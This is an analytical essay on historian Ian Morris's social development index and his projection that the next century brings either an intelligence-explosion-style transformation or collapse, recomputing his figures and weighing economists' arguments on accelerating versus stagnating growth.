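# Ian Morris on whether deep history points to an intelligence explosion

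## Who is Ian Morris, and how does he measure development over 16,000 years?

In October 2023 the historian Ian Morris said that within about a century humanity will probably either become very different from what it has been for the past few thousand years or suffer a collapse, possibly a final one. He flatly rejected the idea of a future that resembles the present, with the same sort of people owning better gadgets. He expected machine intelligence to be central to the change, and he doubted that anyone alive could foresee where it would lead.

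Morris is an archaeologist and historian of the ancient world who holds a chair in classics at Stanford University. According to *Ian Morris*, his profile at Stanford's Europe Center, he studied at Birmingham and Cambridge, moved to the University of Chicago in 1987 and to Stanford in 1995, and directed Stanford's excavation at Monte Polizzo in Sicily between 2000 and 2007. His doctoral thesis was on burial in early Athens, but his later books cover much broader subjects. *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010) compares East and West since the last ice age and traces Western dominance to geography. *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014) argues that wars, by creating large states, have made violent death rarer. *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) is about why moral values change, and *Geography Is Destiny* (2022) follows Britain through 10,000 years.

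Morris's remarks on the coming century come from Wiblin and Harris's *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion* (2023), a podcast episode of nearly three hours from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on which global problems to work on. The host, Rob Wiblin, had interviewed Morris the year before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since then, and Wiblin had reread the last chapter of *Why the West Rules* and found that it seemed newly written. He admitted that AI was some distance from Morris's speciality. Morris agreed, and said that a proper book on the question would need a co-author who knew the technology.

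Wiblin used two terms without defining them. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Each system does part of the research that produces its successor, which then does that research better. A singularity is a change so fast and deep that people before it cannot foresee life after it. An intelligence explosion is one proposed cause of a singularity, but there could be others, such as networking human brains with computers, or into them, which Morris was writing about in 2010.

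There are three different claims here: that large change is coming, that AI will cause it, and that it will come within years because AI improves AI. Someone can believe that large change is coming and think AI a minor part of it, or expect AI to transform everything but only over several generations. Sixteen thousand years of data on food, fuel and cities are evidence about whether large change is coming, but they contain no case of a machine designing a better machine.

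### An index built for another question

Morris began measuring social development to settle a debate over why Western countries came to dominate the world in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, not to forecast the future. Some scholars held that culture, climate or resources had determined the outcome thousands of years ago. Others held that East and West were equally developed until about 1800, when a few strokes of luck gave the West fossil fuels. In *Social Development*, the e-book that documents his numbers, Morris (2010) blamed the stalemate on people using different evidence and definitions. He reasoned that if everyone could see the same two curves, one for the East and one for the West, they could at least argue about the same thing.

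Morris extended the curves to find out when the East would catch up with the West, and got 2103. Both would score roughly 5,000 points by then, compared with the West's 906 in 2000, and he told 80,000 Hours that this surprised him. It counts in his favour that he did not build the index to produce a dramatic forecast. But he made every choice in it to compare East with West, and an index that is good enough to show which is ahead may still be a poor measure of how fast either is developing.

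### How the scoring works

Morris measures social development, which he defines as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done. He insists that it is not a measure of worth or happiness. Modern Japan, with its computerised factories and high-tech hospitals, is more developed than medieval Japan, but this does not show whether its people are better or enjoy life more.

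He breaks this ability into four traits, on the model of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. A trait had to be relevant, well documented and independent of the others, and it could not depend on one culture's tastes, which ruled out the quality of art and literature. These are the four:

- Energy capture is all the energy people take from their surroundings as food, fuel and raw materials, in kilocalories per person per day. It includes the fodder eaten by farm animals and the timber in a house.
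- Organization is the ability to coordinate large numbers of people. Morris uses the population of the largest city as a stand-in.
- War-making capacity is the destructive power a society can field: numbers of fighters, the range and force of their weapons, speed and supply.
- Information technology is the share of people who can read, write and calculate, multiplied by a factor for the speed and reach of the tools they use.

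For each trait, the society that led the world in 2000 gets the maximum of 250 points, and every other society, at every date, gets points in proportion. Morris weights the traits equally because he sees no good reason to favour one or to think that any other weighting would hold for 16,000 years.

The average American in 2000 captured about 230,000 kilocalories of energy a day, which Morris scores at 250 points, so one point equals 920 kilocalories. He puts the Roman Empire's heartland in the first century at 31,000 kilocalories per person per day, or about 34 points. The city of Rome, with a million people, adds a little over 9 points for organization. The legions add 0.12 and Roman literacy adds 0.04, for a total of 43.3.

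The United States led on energy, war and information in 2000, but Tokyo was the largest city, so the West received only 156 points for organization, based on New York's size. This brought the West's total to 906 rather than 1,000. The East scored 565. Morris uses 1,000 points as a convenient size for the scale, and scores can go higher.

Morris scores only two places at each date, the most developed part of the West and the most developed part of the East, which he calls cores. By "West" he means the societies descended from the first farmers of south-west Asia, and by "East" those descended from the first farmers of China's Yellow and Yangzi valleys. The cores move over time; the Western one was in Mesopotamia in 4000 BCE and in the United States by 2000 CE. He doesn't average over a whole region because that would lump industrial England in 1900 together with the Russian peasantry. This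 is sensible for his purpose, but it means that the index tracks the most developed part of each region rather than humanity's average condition, and leaves out India, most of Africa and the civilisations of the Americas before Columbus.

### How far to trust the numbers

Good energy statistics exist for the recent past, but for periods before about 1700 Morris relies on archaeology, on comparison with better-documented societies that grew similar crops with similar tools, and on a rough 1971 sketch by the geoscientist Earl Cook of energy use in six types of society. He concedes that this requires constant guesswork but argues that the guesses do not need to be close. If early humans had each used anything like 200,000 kilocalories a day, he told 80,000 Hours, archaeologists would be digging up their skyscrapers. He is nearly certain that the true figure was between 4,000 and 6,000.

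The scores for war and information are shakier. To link the armies of 1900 with those of 2000, Morris assumes that Western destructive power grew fiftyfold, which he calls a "guesstimate", and he adds that a hundredfold would be just as plausible. For information, he also assumes a fiftyfold rise in the technology's capacity over the same century. He considered using Moore's law, the regular doubling of the computing power a given sum buys, but rejected it because it would have pushed the West's score for 1970 below the smallest amount he could record, when people plainly did have information technology that year.

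These guesses have little effect on the total. If destructive power grew a hundredfold rather than fiftyfold, the West's war score for 1900 drops from 5 points to 2.5, a small change in a total of 170. The equal weights matter much more. War and information both score close to zero in 1900 and 250 in 2000, so each must add nearly 250 points in a century, whatever happened in between. Together they account for two thirds of the West's rise in the twentieth century, while energy accounts for a fifth. The whole index rose more than fivefold over those hundred years, while energy capture rose two and a half times.

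Morris considered measuring energy alone, since the other traits are all ways of using energy. The long-run picture would have looked much the same. He decided against it because modern societies get far more out of each extra unit of energy than earlier ones did, and an energy-only index would not show that.

He also says that errors of 10 per cent in his scores would not change his account, but errors of 20 per cent would prove it wrong. To check, he raised every Western score and lowered every Eastern one, then did the reverse, and looked at whether the same region still led at the same times. This is a good test of which region was ahead but hardly a test of how fast either was growing, because raising all of the West's scores by 10 per cent doesn't change its growth rate.

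### Why the curve looks flat

These are Morris's figures for the Western core at six dates.

| Date | Western core | Energy capture (kcal per person per day) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | South-west Asia | 4,000 | 4.36 |
| 1 CE | Central Mediterranean | 31,000 | 43.30 |
| 1700 | France, Britain, Netherlands | 32,000 | 40.98 |
| 1800 | France, Britain | 38,000 | 50.63 |
| 1900 | Germany, France, Britain, United States | 92,000 | 170.24 |
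| 2000 | United States | 230,000 | 906.37 |

On an ordinary graph of the totals, 20 centimetres tall with 906 at the top, the ice age sits a millimetre above the bottom, Rome at about one centimetre and the year 1800 at just over one. The last two centuries take up the other 19. The graph makes it look as if nothing happened until the steam engine, which is roughly what some economic historians say.

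On a logarithmic graph, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so going from 4 points to 40 takes up as much room as going from 40 to 400. If the same numbers are plotted this way, with the ice-age score at the bottom, the climb to 1800 fills about 9 of the 20 centimetres. The tenfold rise from foraging bands to Rome is now easy to see, and so is the long stall after it, when farming societies kept running into what Morris calls a hard ceiling. The West scored lower in 1700 than it had under the first Roman emperors. The East did better in those centuries, and in *The Measure of Civilization*, the 2013 companion volume on the index, Morris puts it ahead of the West from about 550 to 1750.

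Morris concludes that the period since 1800 is an extreme case of growth that had been going on for thousands of years, not a break with the past. The logarithmic graph only partly supports him. It shows real growth before 1800, but steady percentage growth would appear as a straight line, and more than half of the graph's rise comes in the last 200 of 16,000 years, so the percentage growth rate rose after 1800.

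### Energy and values

Morris thinks a higher score means a different kind of life, not just more of everything. He explains why in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, which began as a set of lectures at Princeton in 2012. People have had three main ways of getting energy: hunting and gathering, farming, and burning fossil fuels. Each works best with certain ways of organising a society, and over time people come to believe that those ways are also morally right.

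Foragers move around in small groups and own little. Most resent anyone who tries to give orders, and they tend to tolerate a good deal of violence. Farming societies need irrigation, roads and ports, and those that organised their construction from the top down beat those that did not. Most people in these societies came to think it natural for commoners to obey kings and wives to obey their husbands. Rulers wanted peasants to plough and pay taxes, so they discouraged them from killing one another. Fossil-fuel societies did best when they let more people take part in business and politics. They brought back a belief in equality, and they tolerate less violence than foragers or farmers did.

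Morris denies that this is determinism, even if it sounds like it. In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he says that energy determines the advantages and drawbacks of people's choices, though people still make those choices. The British of the nineteenth century were free to go on defending slavery, but by the end of the century anyone who did so looked like a crackpot.

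The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow attacked this way of thinking in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). If energy shapes hierarchy, hunter-gatherers should not have had princes, but some seem to have had them. At Sungir, north-east of Moscow, more than 30,000 years ago, people buried their dead, including children, in clothes sewn with thousands of handmade beads, beside mammoth tusks that someone had spent hundreds of hours straightening. On the coast of Peru about 5,000 years ago, people who lived mainly by fishing moved 100,000 tonnes of stone to build the platform for a single pyramid. Graeber and Wengrow infer that people have always been able to choose how to live together, and that large societies do not have to be unequal.

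Morris recommends the book and grants that scholars like himself had glossed over such cases. But he told 80,000 Hours that these places were extraordinarily rich in food. The ice-age burials lie at choke points where mammoths or other game had to pass, and a cold current off Peru brings up enormous shoals of fish. A few people could take control of such a supply and live as chiefs. When the ice age ended, the herds scattered and the princely burials stopped.

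The timing fits, and it is hard to see why people all over Europe would have chosen to give up princes just as the mammoths disappeared. But Morris also says that the total energy Europeans captured probably went up when the ice retreated, even as the rich burials ended. In this case, then, hierarchy depended on how easily a few people could monopolise the energy rather than on the total amount, which is all the index records. (The anthropologist James C. Scott, whom Morris admires, similarly argues that early states lived on grain because a tax collector can see it and seize it at harvest, whereas potatoes can stay in the ground.) A tougher test of the choke-point theory would be to look for choke points where nobody was buried like a prince, but Morris did not mention any such search.

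When Wiblin pointed out that growth of 3.5 per cent a year would make the world economy more than 30 times larger in a century, Morris drew on the link between energy and values. He asked Wiblin to imagine promising the same growth to a band of ice-age hunters. They could not become 30 times richer and remain hunters. They would have to settle in villages, catch new diseases, spend their days ploughing and obey a chief, and they would lose everything they held dear. He thinks a thirtyfold increase would do something comparable to us. That depends on whether the next source of energy differs from coal and oil as much as crops differ from wild game. Solar panels might not, if they power the same factories and cities.

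## Does his projection for 2100 follow from the historical record?

Morris projects that both regions will reach about 5,000 points by 2100 and that the East will overtake the West in 2103. This assumes that development keeps growing as it did in the twentieth century. Development would then change more than four times as much in one century as it did in the previous 16,000 years. In a 2013 talk at the Carnegie Council, Morris called his assumption conservative because development seemed to have sped up since 2000.

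His confidence in the date varies with where he is speaking. He told the Carnegie audience that 2103 was a perfect prediction because it was precise and he would be dead before anyone could check it. In The Daily Beast's *Ian Morris's Big Idea* (2013), he said there was "no particular reason to think this prediction will come true" and called that outcome highly unlikely. Yet The Stanford Daily, the university's student newspaper, reported a talk in which he showed the same crossing and said that the process "is driven by geography and cannot be reversed".

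Mostly, though, he offers the projection as a way of seeing what one assumption implies. That makes it worth redoing the sum.

### Linear growth would not get there

Morris calls the projection "linear", both at Carnegie and on the podcast. Linear growth normally means adding the same number of points each year. The tables in Morris's e-book give the West 170.24 points in 1900 and 906.37 in 2000, a gain of 736. Another 736 would bring it to about 1,640 in 2100, far short of 5,000. The East went from 71.09 to 564.83, a gain of 494. At these rates the gap would keep widening, and the East would never catch up.

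A constant-rate projection, which assumes the same percentage growth each year, gives roughly 5,000. The West's score grew by a factor of 5.32 over the twentieth century, which is 1.7 per cent a year, or a doubling every 41 years. At that rate, its score *t* years after 2000 is 906 × 5.32^(*t*/100), or about 4,830 in 2100. This projection is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which may be all Morris means by "linear".

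The projection also depends on what one chooses to extend. Morris's index is the sum of four traits, each of which grew at a different rate. Here is what his tables give for 2100 under three assumptions.

| What stays the same as in the twentieth century | West in 2100 | East in 2100 | East overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained per century | 1,640 | 1,060 | Never |
| Percentage growth of the total | 4,830 | 4,490 | 2118 |
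| Percentage growth of each trait | 33,100 | 123,000 | 2036 |

None of these gives 2103. Constant growth of the totals puts the crossing in 2118, at about 6,500 points. But you get Morris's date exactly if you calculate both scores for 2100 and 2200 at constant percentage growth, then join the points with straight lines, as a spreadsheet does when it draws a chart. Between those years the West goes from 4,830 to 25,700 and the East from 4,490 to 35,700, and the two lines cross a little over three years after 2100.

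Morris may have done it this way, which would also explain the word "linear", although these lines cross at about 5,500 points rather than 5,000. If he did, the precision he joked about to 80,000 Hours (not 2102, not 2104) comes from plotting a steep curve at hundred-year intervals.

In the twentieth century the East's score grew about 2.1 per cent a year and the West's 1.7 per cent, so the East was growing only about a quarter faster, not "almost 50 percent faster" as Morris told the Daily Beast. His figure matches the ratio of the total increases over the century, when the East's score multiplied by 7.9 and the West's by 5.3.

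### War and information do most of the work

The total score cannot keep growing at a constant rate if its parts grow at different constant rates, because the faster-growing parts make up more and more of the total and its growth speeds up towards theirs. Between 1900 and 2000 the West's energy and organization scores each multiplied by 2.5, its war score by 50 and its information score by 78. If each part grew at the same rate for another century, war and information would supply 97 per cent of the resulting total of 33,100 points.

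Excluding war-making and information technology, the West's score grew only 2.5-fold in the twentieth century, rather than 5.3-fold. At that rate, energy capture would reach about 575,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2100. It would have to reach 1.2 million to keep pace with Morris's projection of 5,000 points.

Morris told the Carnegie audience to expect cities of 140 million people by 2100. He seems to have multiplied Tokyo's population in 2000, 26.7 million, by the growth in the West's total score, but that growth has little to do with cities. If New York's successor outgrows New York by the same factor as New York outgrew the London of 1900, it will have 42 million people. If Tokyo grows by the same factor as it did in the twentieth century, it will have 400 million, more than three times the present population of Japan. Morris did tell 80,000 Hours, though, that scaling up today's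 cities and power stations misses the point, because a 5,000-point world would differ from ours in ways nobody now knows how to ask about.

The information scores are the most fragile. Morris gives Japan 30 points for literacy and numeracy in 1900 and multiplies them by 0.01, because its technology was still largely pre-electrical, for a score of 0.3. For 2000 he gives Japan 100 points and multiplies them by 1.89, for a score of 189. He gave the United States a higher multiplier, 2.5, because it had 62 computers per 100 people to Japan's 35, and far more internet hosts. Between 1900 and 2000, Japan's multiplier rose 189-fold, while its points for literacy and numeracy a little more than tripled.

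Suppose Morris had given Japan in 1900 a multiplier of 0.05, the figure he used for the West. Japan's information score that year would have been 1.5 instead of 0.3. This would barely change the total for 1900, and the constant-rate crossing would move only from 2118 to 2123. But in the trait-by-trait projection, the East's score for 2100 would fall from 123,000 to 28,000, putting it behind the West. A forecast for 2100 should not depend so heavily on a change of 1.2 points in 1900.

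### The error tests answer a different question

Morris found that if every Western score is cut by 10 per cent and every Eastern score is raised by 10 per cent, the West leads for 56 per cent of the time since the ice age, down from 92.5 per cent. If the changes are reversed, the East still leads for seven centuries. So the pattern he wants to explain remains in both cases.

Errors of 20 per cent in the scores would break the pattern, but they would also imply an implausible history. In one version, Rome in 1 CE comes within five points of industrial Japan in 1900. In the other, the West catches up with the East only in 1828 and loses its lead again in 2003. Morris concludes that his scores cannot be off by as much as 20 per cent. This argument rules out a consistent bias of that size against one region, but not a large error in a single trait or century.

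The 10 per cent margin of error that Morris accepts covers a century of possible dates for the crossing. Assuming constant growth, raising Western scores by a tenth and lowering Eastern ones by a tenth puts it in 2168. The opposite correction puts it in 2068.

The projection of 5,000 points is less sensitive to errors in the scores. A 10% error in the West's 1900 score alone would put its 2100 score between about 4,400 and 5,400. The main weakness is Morris's choice of what to add together, which can't be tested by varying the finished scores by a percentage.

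### Has growth itself been speeding up?

Morris replies that constant growth is too cautious an assumption. He told 80,000 Hours that growth has not only been exponential but that "the exponent has been growing as well". If growth is accelerating, 5,000 points would be a low estimate. We can check this claim against the average annual growth rates that his own totals imply:

| Period | West | East |
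|---|---|---|
| 14,000–4000 BCE | 0.009% | 0.006% |
| 4000 BCE–1 CE | 0.034% | 0.038% |
| 1–1700 CE | −0.003% | 0.017% |
| 1700–1800 | 0.21% | 0.09% |
| 1800–1900 | 1.2% | 0.36% |
| 1900–2000 | 1.7% | 2.1% |

Growth did speed up after farming began, and enormously so after 1700. In between, farming societies went through a long stall. The West's score fell as low as 28.47 points in 700 CE, and even the East's grew more slowly than before. The highest score anywhere rose 5 per cent in 1,700 years, from Rome's 43.30 in 1 CE to China's 45.29 in 1700.

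Another test is to apply the method to earlier periods. Projecting the West's growth rate from 1700 to 1800 forward another century gives 63 points for 1900, but the actual score was 170. Projecting the rate from 1800 to 1900 gives 572 for 2000, but the actual score was 906. So the method has underestimated growth in the industrial age, as Morris says. But in 1 CE, a projection from the previous century of Roman growth would have given 53 points for 100 CE and ever more after that. Rome was already at its peak, and the West did not reach 53 points until after 1800.

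Wiblin's case for acceleration was that growth was negligible among hunter-gatherers, noticeable among farmers and much faster after industrialisation, and that it might speed up again. If world economic growth tripled from 3.5 to 10.5 per cent a year, the economy would be 22,000 times larger after a century. Wiblin asked whether the early data were good enough to support this argument. Morris answered that foragers cannot have grown by even 1 per cent a year, or there would have been trillions of them long before farming. He admitted that lower estimates are harder to be sure of.

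That argument is sound, but it establishes only the average over a very long time, not whether growth sped up gradually or in a few jumps. Economists who work on this question disagree. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry), each roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. He tentatively inferred that a new mode might arrive within a century and double the economy in days rather than years.

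In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman used a single equation instead of dividing history into eras. In his equation, a bigger economy grows at a faster percentage rate, with random shocks added. Output that grows this way reaches infinity on a definite date, and Roodman's median date was 2047. He took this as a sign that the equation must fail at some point, not as a prediction of infinite wealth. He also noted that the world economy has grown more slowly since the 1970s than the equation implies.

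In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel objected that estimates of population and output for most of the period before 1500 are close to guesswork, and that they fit long stretches of steady growth with an occasional jump about as well as they fit continuous acceleration. If so, the main evidence for acceleration is one event, the industrial revolution.

Morris's index doesn't settle whether growth follows Hanson's jumps or Roodman's smooth curve, partly because it tracks what the leading societies could do, while Hanson and Roodman count the output of everyone alive. Between 1 CE and 1700, world population at least doubled while the top score hardly moved. Still, his numbers look more like Hanson's jumps. If history moves by jumps, large change is quite possible in this century, but extending the twentieth century's growth rate is a poor way to predict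 when it will come or how big it will be.

### The turkey and the trend line

Morris defends his approach with a story about a turkey that fears the worst every morning but is fed corn instead. After 300-odd days it decides that mornings are safe, but then Thanksgiving comes and the farmer cuts off its head. The turkey reasoned inductively, from what had happened so far. To reason deductively, it would have needed to understand the human calendar. Morris thinks that people who expect the future to resemble the present are making the turkey's mistake, and that it is better to think "primarily deductively", starting from the long-run trends.

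Extending a trend is also induction. A turkey that charted its weight every day would have forecast that it would keep growing past Thanksgiving. A longer record helps only if it includes events that broke the trend. Morris's record includes several collapses, and he says that anyone who uses the trends must also study the forces that drive and disrupt them. That seems right, but his 2103 projection leaves those forces out. It uses only each region's scores for 1900 and 2000.

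*The West and the East* (2013), a post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, makes a similar complaint about the whole index. It argues that Morris redescribes the facts instead of explaining them, and calls his projection into the coming century "overblown". The first charge is a little unfair, because Morris says outright that the index does not explain the facts, and he offers geography as the explanation in *Why the West Rules*.

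However, geography does not help much in predicting 2100. At Carnegie, Morris said that change is now so great that geography is beginning to lose a lot of its meaning, which is hard to reconcile with a shift that geography makes irreversible. An audience member suggested that modern communications might let people spread out, so that a huge city would be a sign of poor organization. Morris agreed that this could happen and said that indexes like his might look like "a great joke in 20 or 30 years' time". He compared himself to Thomas Malthus, who argued that the human condition could never improve just as the industrial revolution was improving it.

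### What has happened since 2000

A quarter of the century has passed, which is enough to check part of the forecast. If American energy capture had kept growing at its twentieth-century rate, it would have risen from 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2000 to about 289,000 in 2025. But according to the US Energy Information Administration, primary energy use fell from roughly 340 million British thermal units per person in 2000 to roughly 280 million in 2023. In Morris's units, that is a fall from about 235,000 kilocalories a day to about 193,000, a third below the 2025 projection. These figures leave out food and the energy other countries use to make America's imports. Adding these would narrow the gap but hardly close it.

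Americans get more out of each unit of energy than they did in 2000, so they have not become less capable. This is why Morris did not want to measure energy alone. But if energy isn't growing, growth in the total has to come from something else. War-making is unlikely to provide it. To repeat its fiftyfold rise, destructive power would have to grow by 4 per cent a year, and Morris himself says that the number of nuclear warheads has fallen by 90 per cent since the 1980s.

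To be on course for 5,000 points in 2100, the West should have scored about 1,380 in 2025. If its scores for war and organization have not changed since 2000, and its energy score has dropped to 210, it would need about 760 points from information. Morris already gave the United States full marks for literacy in 2000, so the whole increase would have to come from the multiplier, which would have to rise from 2.5 to about 7.6. Smartphones and chatbots may well justify a multiplier of 7.6, but they may also justify 76, in which case the forecast was far too low. Morris chose the earlier multipliers by judgement, and somebody would have to choose this one in the same way.

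## Why does he expect transformation or collapse rather than more of the same?

Morris would reject the idea of a stable future even if the 5,000-point projection turned out to be wrong. Wiblin asked him about three possibilities: humanity goes extinct, technology advances rapidly and turns people or their successors into something far more powerful, or life goes on much as it does now with faster phones and nicer houses. Morris told 80,000 Hours that the last was "so unlikely we can just dismiss it out of hand".

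Morris was just as blunt in *Why the West Rules—For Now*, a talk he gave in 2010 when his book of the same title came out. He said there were only two possible outcomes, which he called the Singularity and Nightfall, and described the century as a race between them. A reviewer in the Australian magazine Quadrant remarked that readers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Isaac Asimov would recognise the pair. In Asimov's story "Nightfall" (1941), darkness falls on a planet with six suns once every two thousand years or so, people burn their cities for light, and their descendants start again, whereas after Morris's Nightfall there might be nobody able to start again.

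Morris would "bet the farm on" extinction, because almost every species that has ever lived has died out. He admits that this is a truism. It is also a poor guide to the present century, because mammal species typically last about a million years, which puts the natural risk of extinction at roughly one in 10,000 per century. He worries about the risks that people have added, above all nuclear war.

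Morris calls the expectation of a stable future "the Star Trek fallacy". As a boy he noticed that the starship's crew lived like people in 1960s Los Angeles, with a middle-aged white man in charge and a black woman answering the phones. He argues that people who could cross the galaxy would have changed in every other way too. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out a century of modest improvements to cars and kitchens. Morris argues against that possibility by pointing out that people cannot live indefinitely by burning a finite stock of fuel that heats the planet. He told Wiblin and Harris in 2022 that he thinks the way we live in this century is probably a short-lived aberration.

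### The ceiling that stopped Rome and Song China

A farming society gets nearly all its energy from plants, which people and animals eat or burn, so its land limits how much energy it can use. Morris calls this limit a hard ceiling and puts it at roughly 30,000 kilocalories per person per day. When farmers grew more food, they raised more children, who ate the surplus. But gains in other forms of energy, such as fuel and building materials, accumulated, and they raised energy use in the most developed part of China from 8,000 kilocalories per person per day in 3000 BCE to 30,000 in 1100 CE.

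Rome reached 31,000 in the first century and then fell back. The city of Rome still had about 800,000 people in 400 CE. In 439 the empire lost North Africa, which had supplied much of the city's grain, and by about 600 the city had perhaps 20,000 to 40,000 people.

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) reached about the same level a thousand years later. In 1078 it produced 75,000 to 150,000 tons of iron, about two and a half times as much as England and Wales in 1640. The woods around Kaifeng, the capital, could not have supplied enough charcoal for this, so ironmasters learned to smelt with coke. By 1050 coal was 30 to 50 per cent cheaper than firewood. Even so, energy capture peaked at about 30,500 kilocalories around 1200 and had fallen to 29,000 by 1400, after a century or more of shrinking population and ruined cities.

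The Song had fossil fuel but no engine that could turn its heat into motion. The historian Mark Elvin, whose theory Morris discusses, thought that Chinese farming and industry had become so good at using muscle and water that the first clumsy steps towards coal-powered machinery would have lowered output, so nobody had a reason to take them. In eighteenth-century Britain, Atlantic trade had pushed up wages, which gave manufacturers who wanted to compete with lower-wage countries a strong reason to try machines.

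The ceiling is softer than its name suggests. By Morris's own figures, the East captured 33,000 kilocalories in 1700 and 36,000 in 1800, when it burned plenty of coal in stoves but had no steam power. Some of the evidence is also circular. Nobody knows how much energy Song China captured. Morris keeps his estimate well below 38,000, the Western figure for 1800, partly because China had no industrial revolution, so he can't use that estimate to show that societies without one stay under the ceiling.

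Still, two great farming empires, Rome and Song China, stalled at what looks like a similar level, and growth took off only when people burned coal in engines. Morris thinks fossil-fuel societies are now running up against limits of their own. The comparison is imperfect, because the Romans had no alternative to muscle, wood, wind and water, whereas solar and nuclear power stations already exist. Morris grants part of this. In 2010 he said that people today know far more about their problem than the Romans or the Song did, and that he thought they could put off Nightfall, his term for a global collapse.

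### One experiment instead of many

Past collapses were regional. After 1200 BCE, states collapsed from Greece to western Iran and south into Egypt. The largest Western cities shrank from about 80,000 people to 50,000, and none exceeded the earlier peak until about 700 BCE. The West's energy capture fell again after 200 CE and after 1300, but each time it lost only part of its earlier gains and later recovered.

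Help often came from outside. While western Europe was poor and divided, the Chinese developed ocean-going ships and guns. The oldest known gun, from Manchuria, dates from 1288, and by 1328 someone had drawn a much better one in a manuscript now in Oxford. Europeans used both inventions to take over the Atlantic, and the trade that followed helped start the industrial revolution. The Second World War devastated Europe and East Asia but spared North America, and within 50 years the damaged regions were far above their pre-war level.

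Morris argues that humanity is now running a single global experiment, so a crash would leave nobody outside it to restart growth. The dangers are also global. *Is the west still the best* lists nuclear weapons, climate change, mass migration, epidemics and shortages of food and water.

Most of that list matches the five factors he finds in every great collapse: uncontrolled migration, state failure, famine, epidemics and climate change. Nuclear war, which he considers the biggest threat, is new. He fears it because every major shift in wealth and power has come with massive violence, and he expects another such shift, from West to East. By 2013 Morris had added it to his race, alongside transformation and catastrophe. He compares the United States to Britain before 1914, a power that once deterred others from war but that its rivals increasingly think they can defy. The world has far fewer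 warheads than in the 1980s, but he reckons enough remain to fight the Second World War in a single day.

All this explains why a collapse would be worse now, but not why it would be more likely. A global economy can ship grain to a region whose harvest has failed, and libraries on every continent hold copies of the world's technical knowledge. A war between northern powers might leave working governments in parts of the southern hemisphere. Wiblin suggested that a nuclear war might delay everything by a hundred years rather than end it, which would be neither a Singularity nor a permanent Nightfall.

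Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, agrees with Morris about the single system but not about what brings societies down. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025) he argues that large hierarchies grow up where a few people can seize stored grain, monopolise weapons and keep others from leaving. Inequality then weakens these societies until a drought or an invasion destroys them. Many ordinary people did better afterwards, and skeletons suggest that they grew taller after Rome fell. Morris's index shows a long decline after the same event, which is consistent with his warning that development is not happiness. But Kemp doesn't expect anyone to benefit next time, because states now have nuclear weapons and few people know how to feed themselves.

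Morris has also suggested that disaster might speed up the transformation. In *The Next Giant Step for Humans* (2011), an excerpt from the last chapter of his book, he notes that East Africa's forests dried out about 1.8 million years ago and that bigger-brained humans then did better than their predecessors. He says a harsh twenty-first century might similarly favour minds that merge brain and machine. This seems unlikely, because evolution had thousands of generations to work, whereas people can make computer chips only while factories, power grids and shipping keep running.

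### The case for stagnation

Wiblin pressed Morris on a less dramatic possibility, that growth will peter out. He said most economists think technology improved faster between 1920 and 1970 than in the 50 years after.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured one likely cause in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chipmakers kept Moore's law going for decades, but doubling a chip's density took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it did in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the growth that a given amount of research produced halved about every 13 years.

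Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, worked out what this means for a shrinking population in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In his model people produce ideas, and each advance makes the next one harder. In the long run, ideas grow at the rate

growth in ideas = growth in the number of researchers ÷ β,

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3 for the United States, so productivity growth of 1 per cent a year takes 3 per cent more researchers every year. If their number stays constant, growth fades towards zero. If birth rates stay so low that the population keeps falling, knowledge and living standards level off while humanity slowly dwindles.

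Morris told 80,000 Hours that the economists who worry about stagnation "are wrong", because they look mainly at the richest countries. Growth slows there as economies mature, but the technology spreads, and Japan, South Korea and China each grew by about 10 per cent a year while adopting it. That is a fair point about world growth, but copying can't drive growth in countries that have nobody left to copy. This also weakens his own projection. The East's score rose eightfold in the twentieth century largely because, as Morris writes in his e-book, it learned to exploit energy sources that Westerners had pioneered. Once the East has caught up, it will need new ideas, which are getting harder for everyone to find.

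Morris argues that even if birth rates fall, a smaller population could keep innovating because computers already multiply human effort so much, even if nobody ever built a better one. But a fixed multiplier only delays the slowdown. If existing machines eventually made every researcher ten times as productive, but research yielded half as much every 13 years, the gain would be gone in about 43 years. Researchers also had computers during much of the period that Bloom studied, and ideas still got harder to find. To escape the problem, people need tools that keep improving or that can do the research themselves.

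Wiblin also said that if such machines were 50 to 150 years away, the stagnationists would have good reason to worry. At the end of 2026, even 50 years looks far too long, and this shorter timeline weakens the stagnation case more than anything in Morris's historical record does.

Morris's best-known argument here is that even keeping things as they are would require a revolution. If technology froze today, people would go on burning coal and oil until the damage caused a collapse. Preventing that would mean replacing fossil fuels and cleaning up the air and the oceans, and the technology needed to do so would transform everything else. He likes to quote Giuseppe Tomasi di Lampedusa's novel *The Leopard*, in which a character says that everything must change if things are to stay the same.

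This is a good answer to anyone who thinks technology will stop, but Bloom and Jones describe slowing growth, which still leaves room for better batteries and solar panels. If the West's score grew by 1 per cent a year in this century instead of 1.7, it would reach about 2,450 points in 2100. Economists would call that a disappointing century, yet it would add more points than the previous 16,000 years. By Morris's measure, even this kind of stagnation is an enormous change. Whether people would experience it as one depends on whether the extra points bring a new way of life or only more of the present one. Morris told Wiblin that they might both "end up being surprised by how much doesn't change".

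### Has the growth arrived?

In 2023 Morris conceded that the new technologies had not yet produced growth like that of the fossil-fuel era, but he said it "is about to hit us in a big way". Three years later, that growth is hard to find in the productivity figures. Output per hour in American businesses has been growing by roughly 2 per cent a year, which is close to the average since the late 1940s and below the nearly 3 per cent a year of the decade after 1995, when businesses took up the internet.

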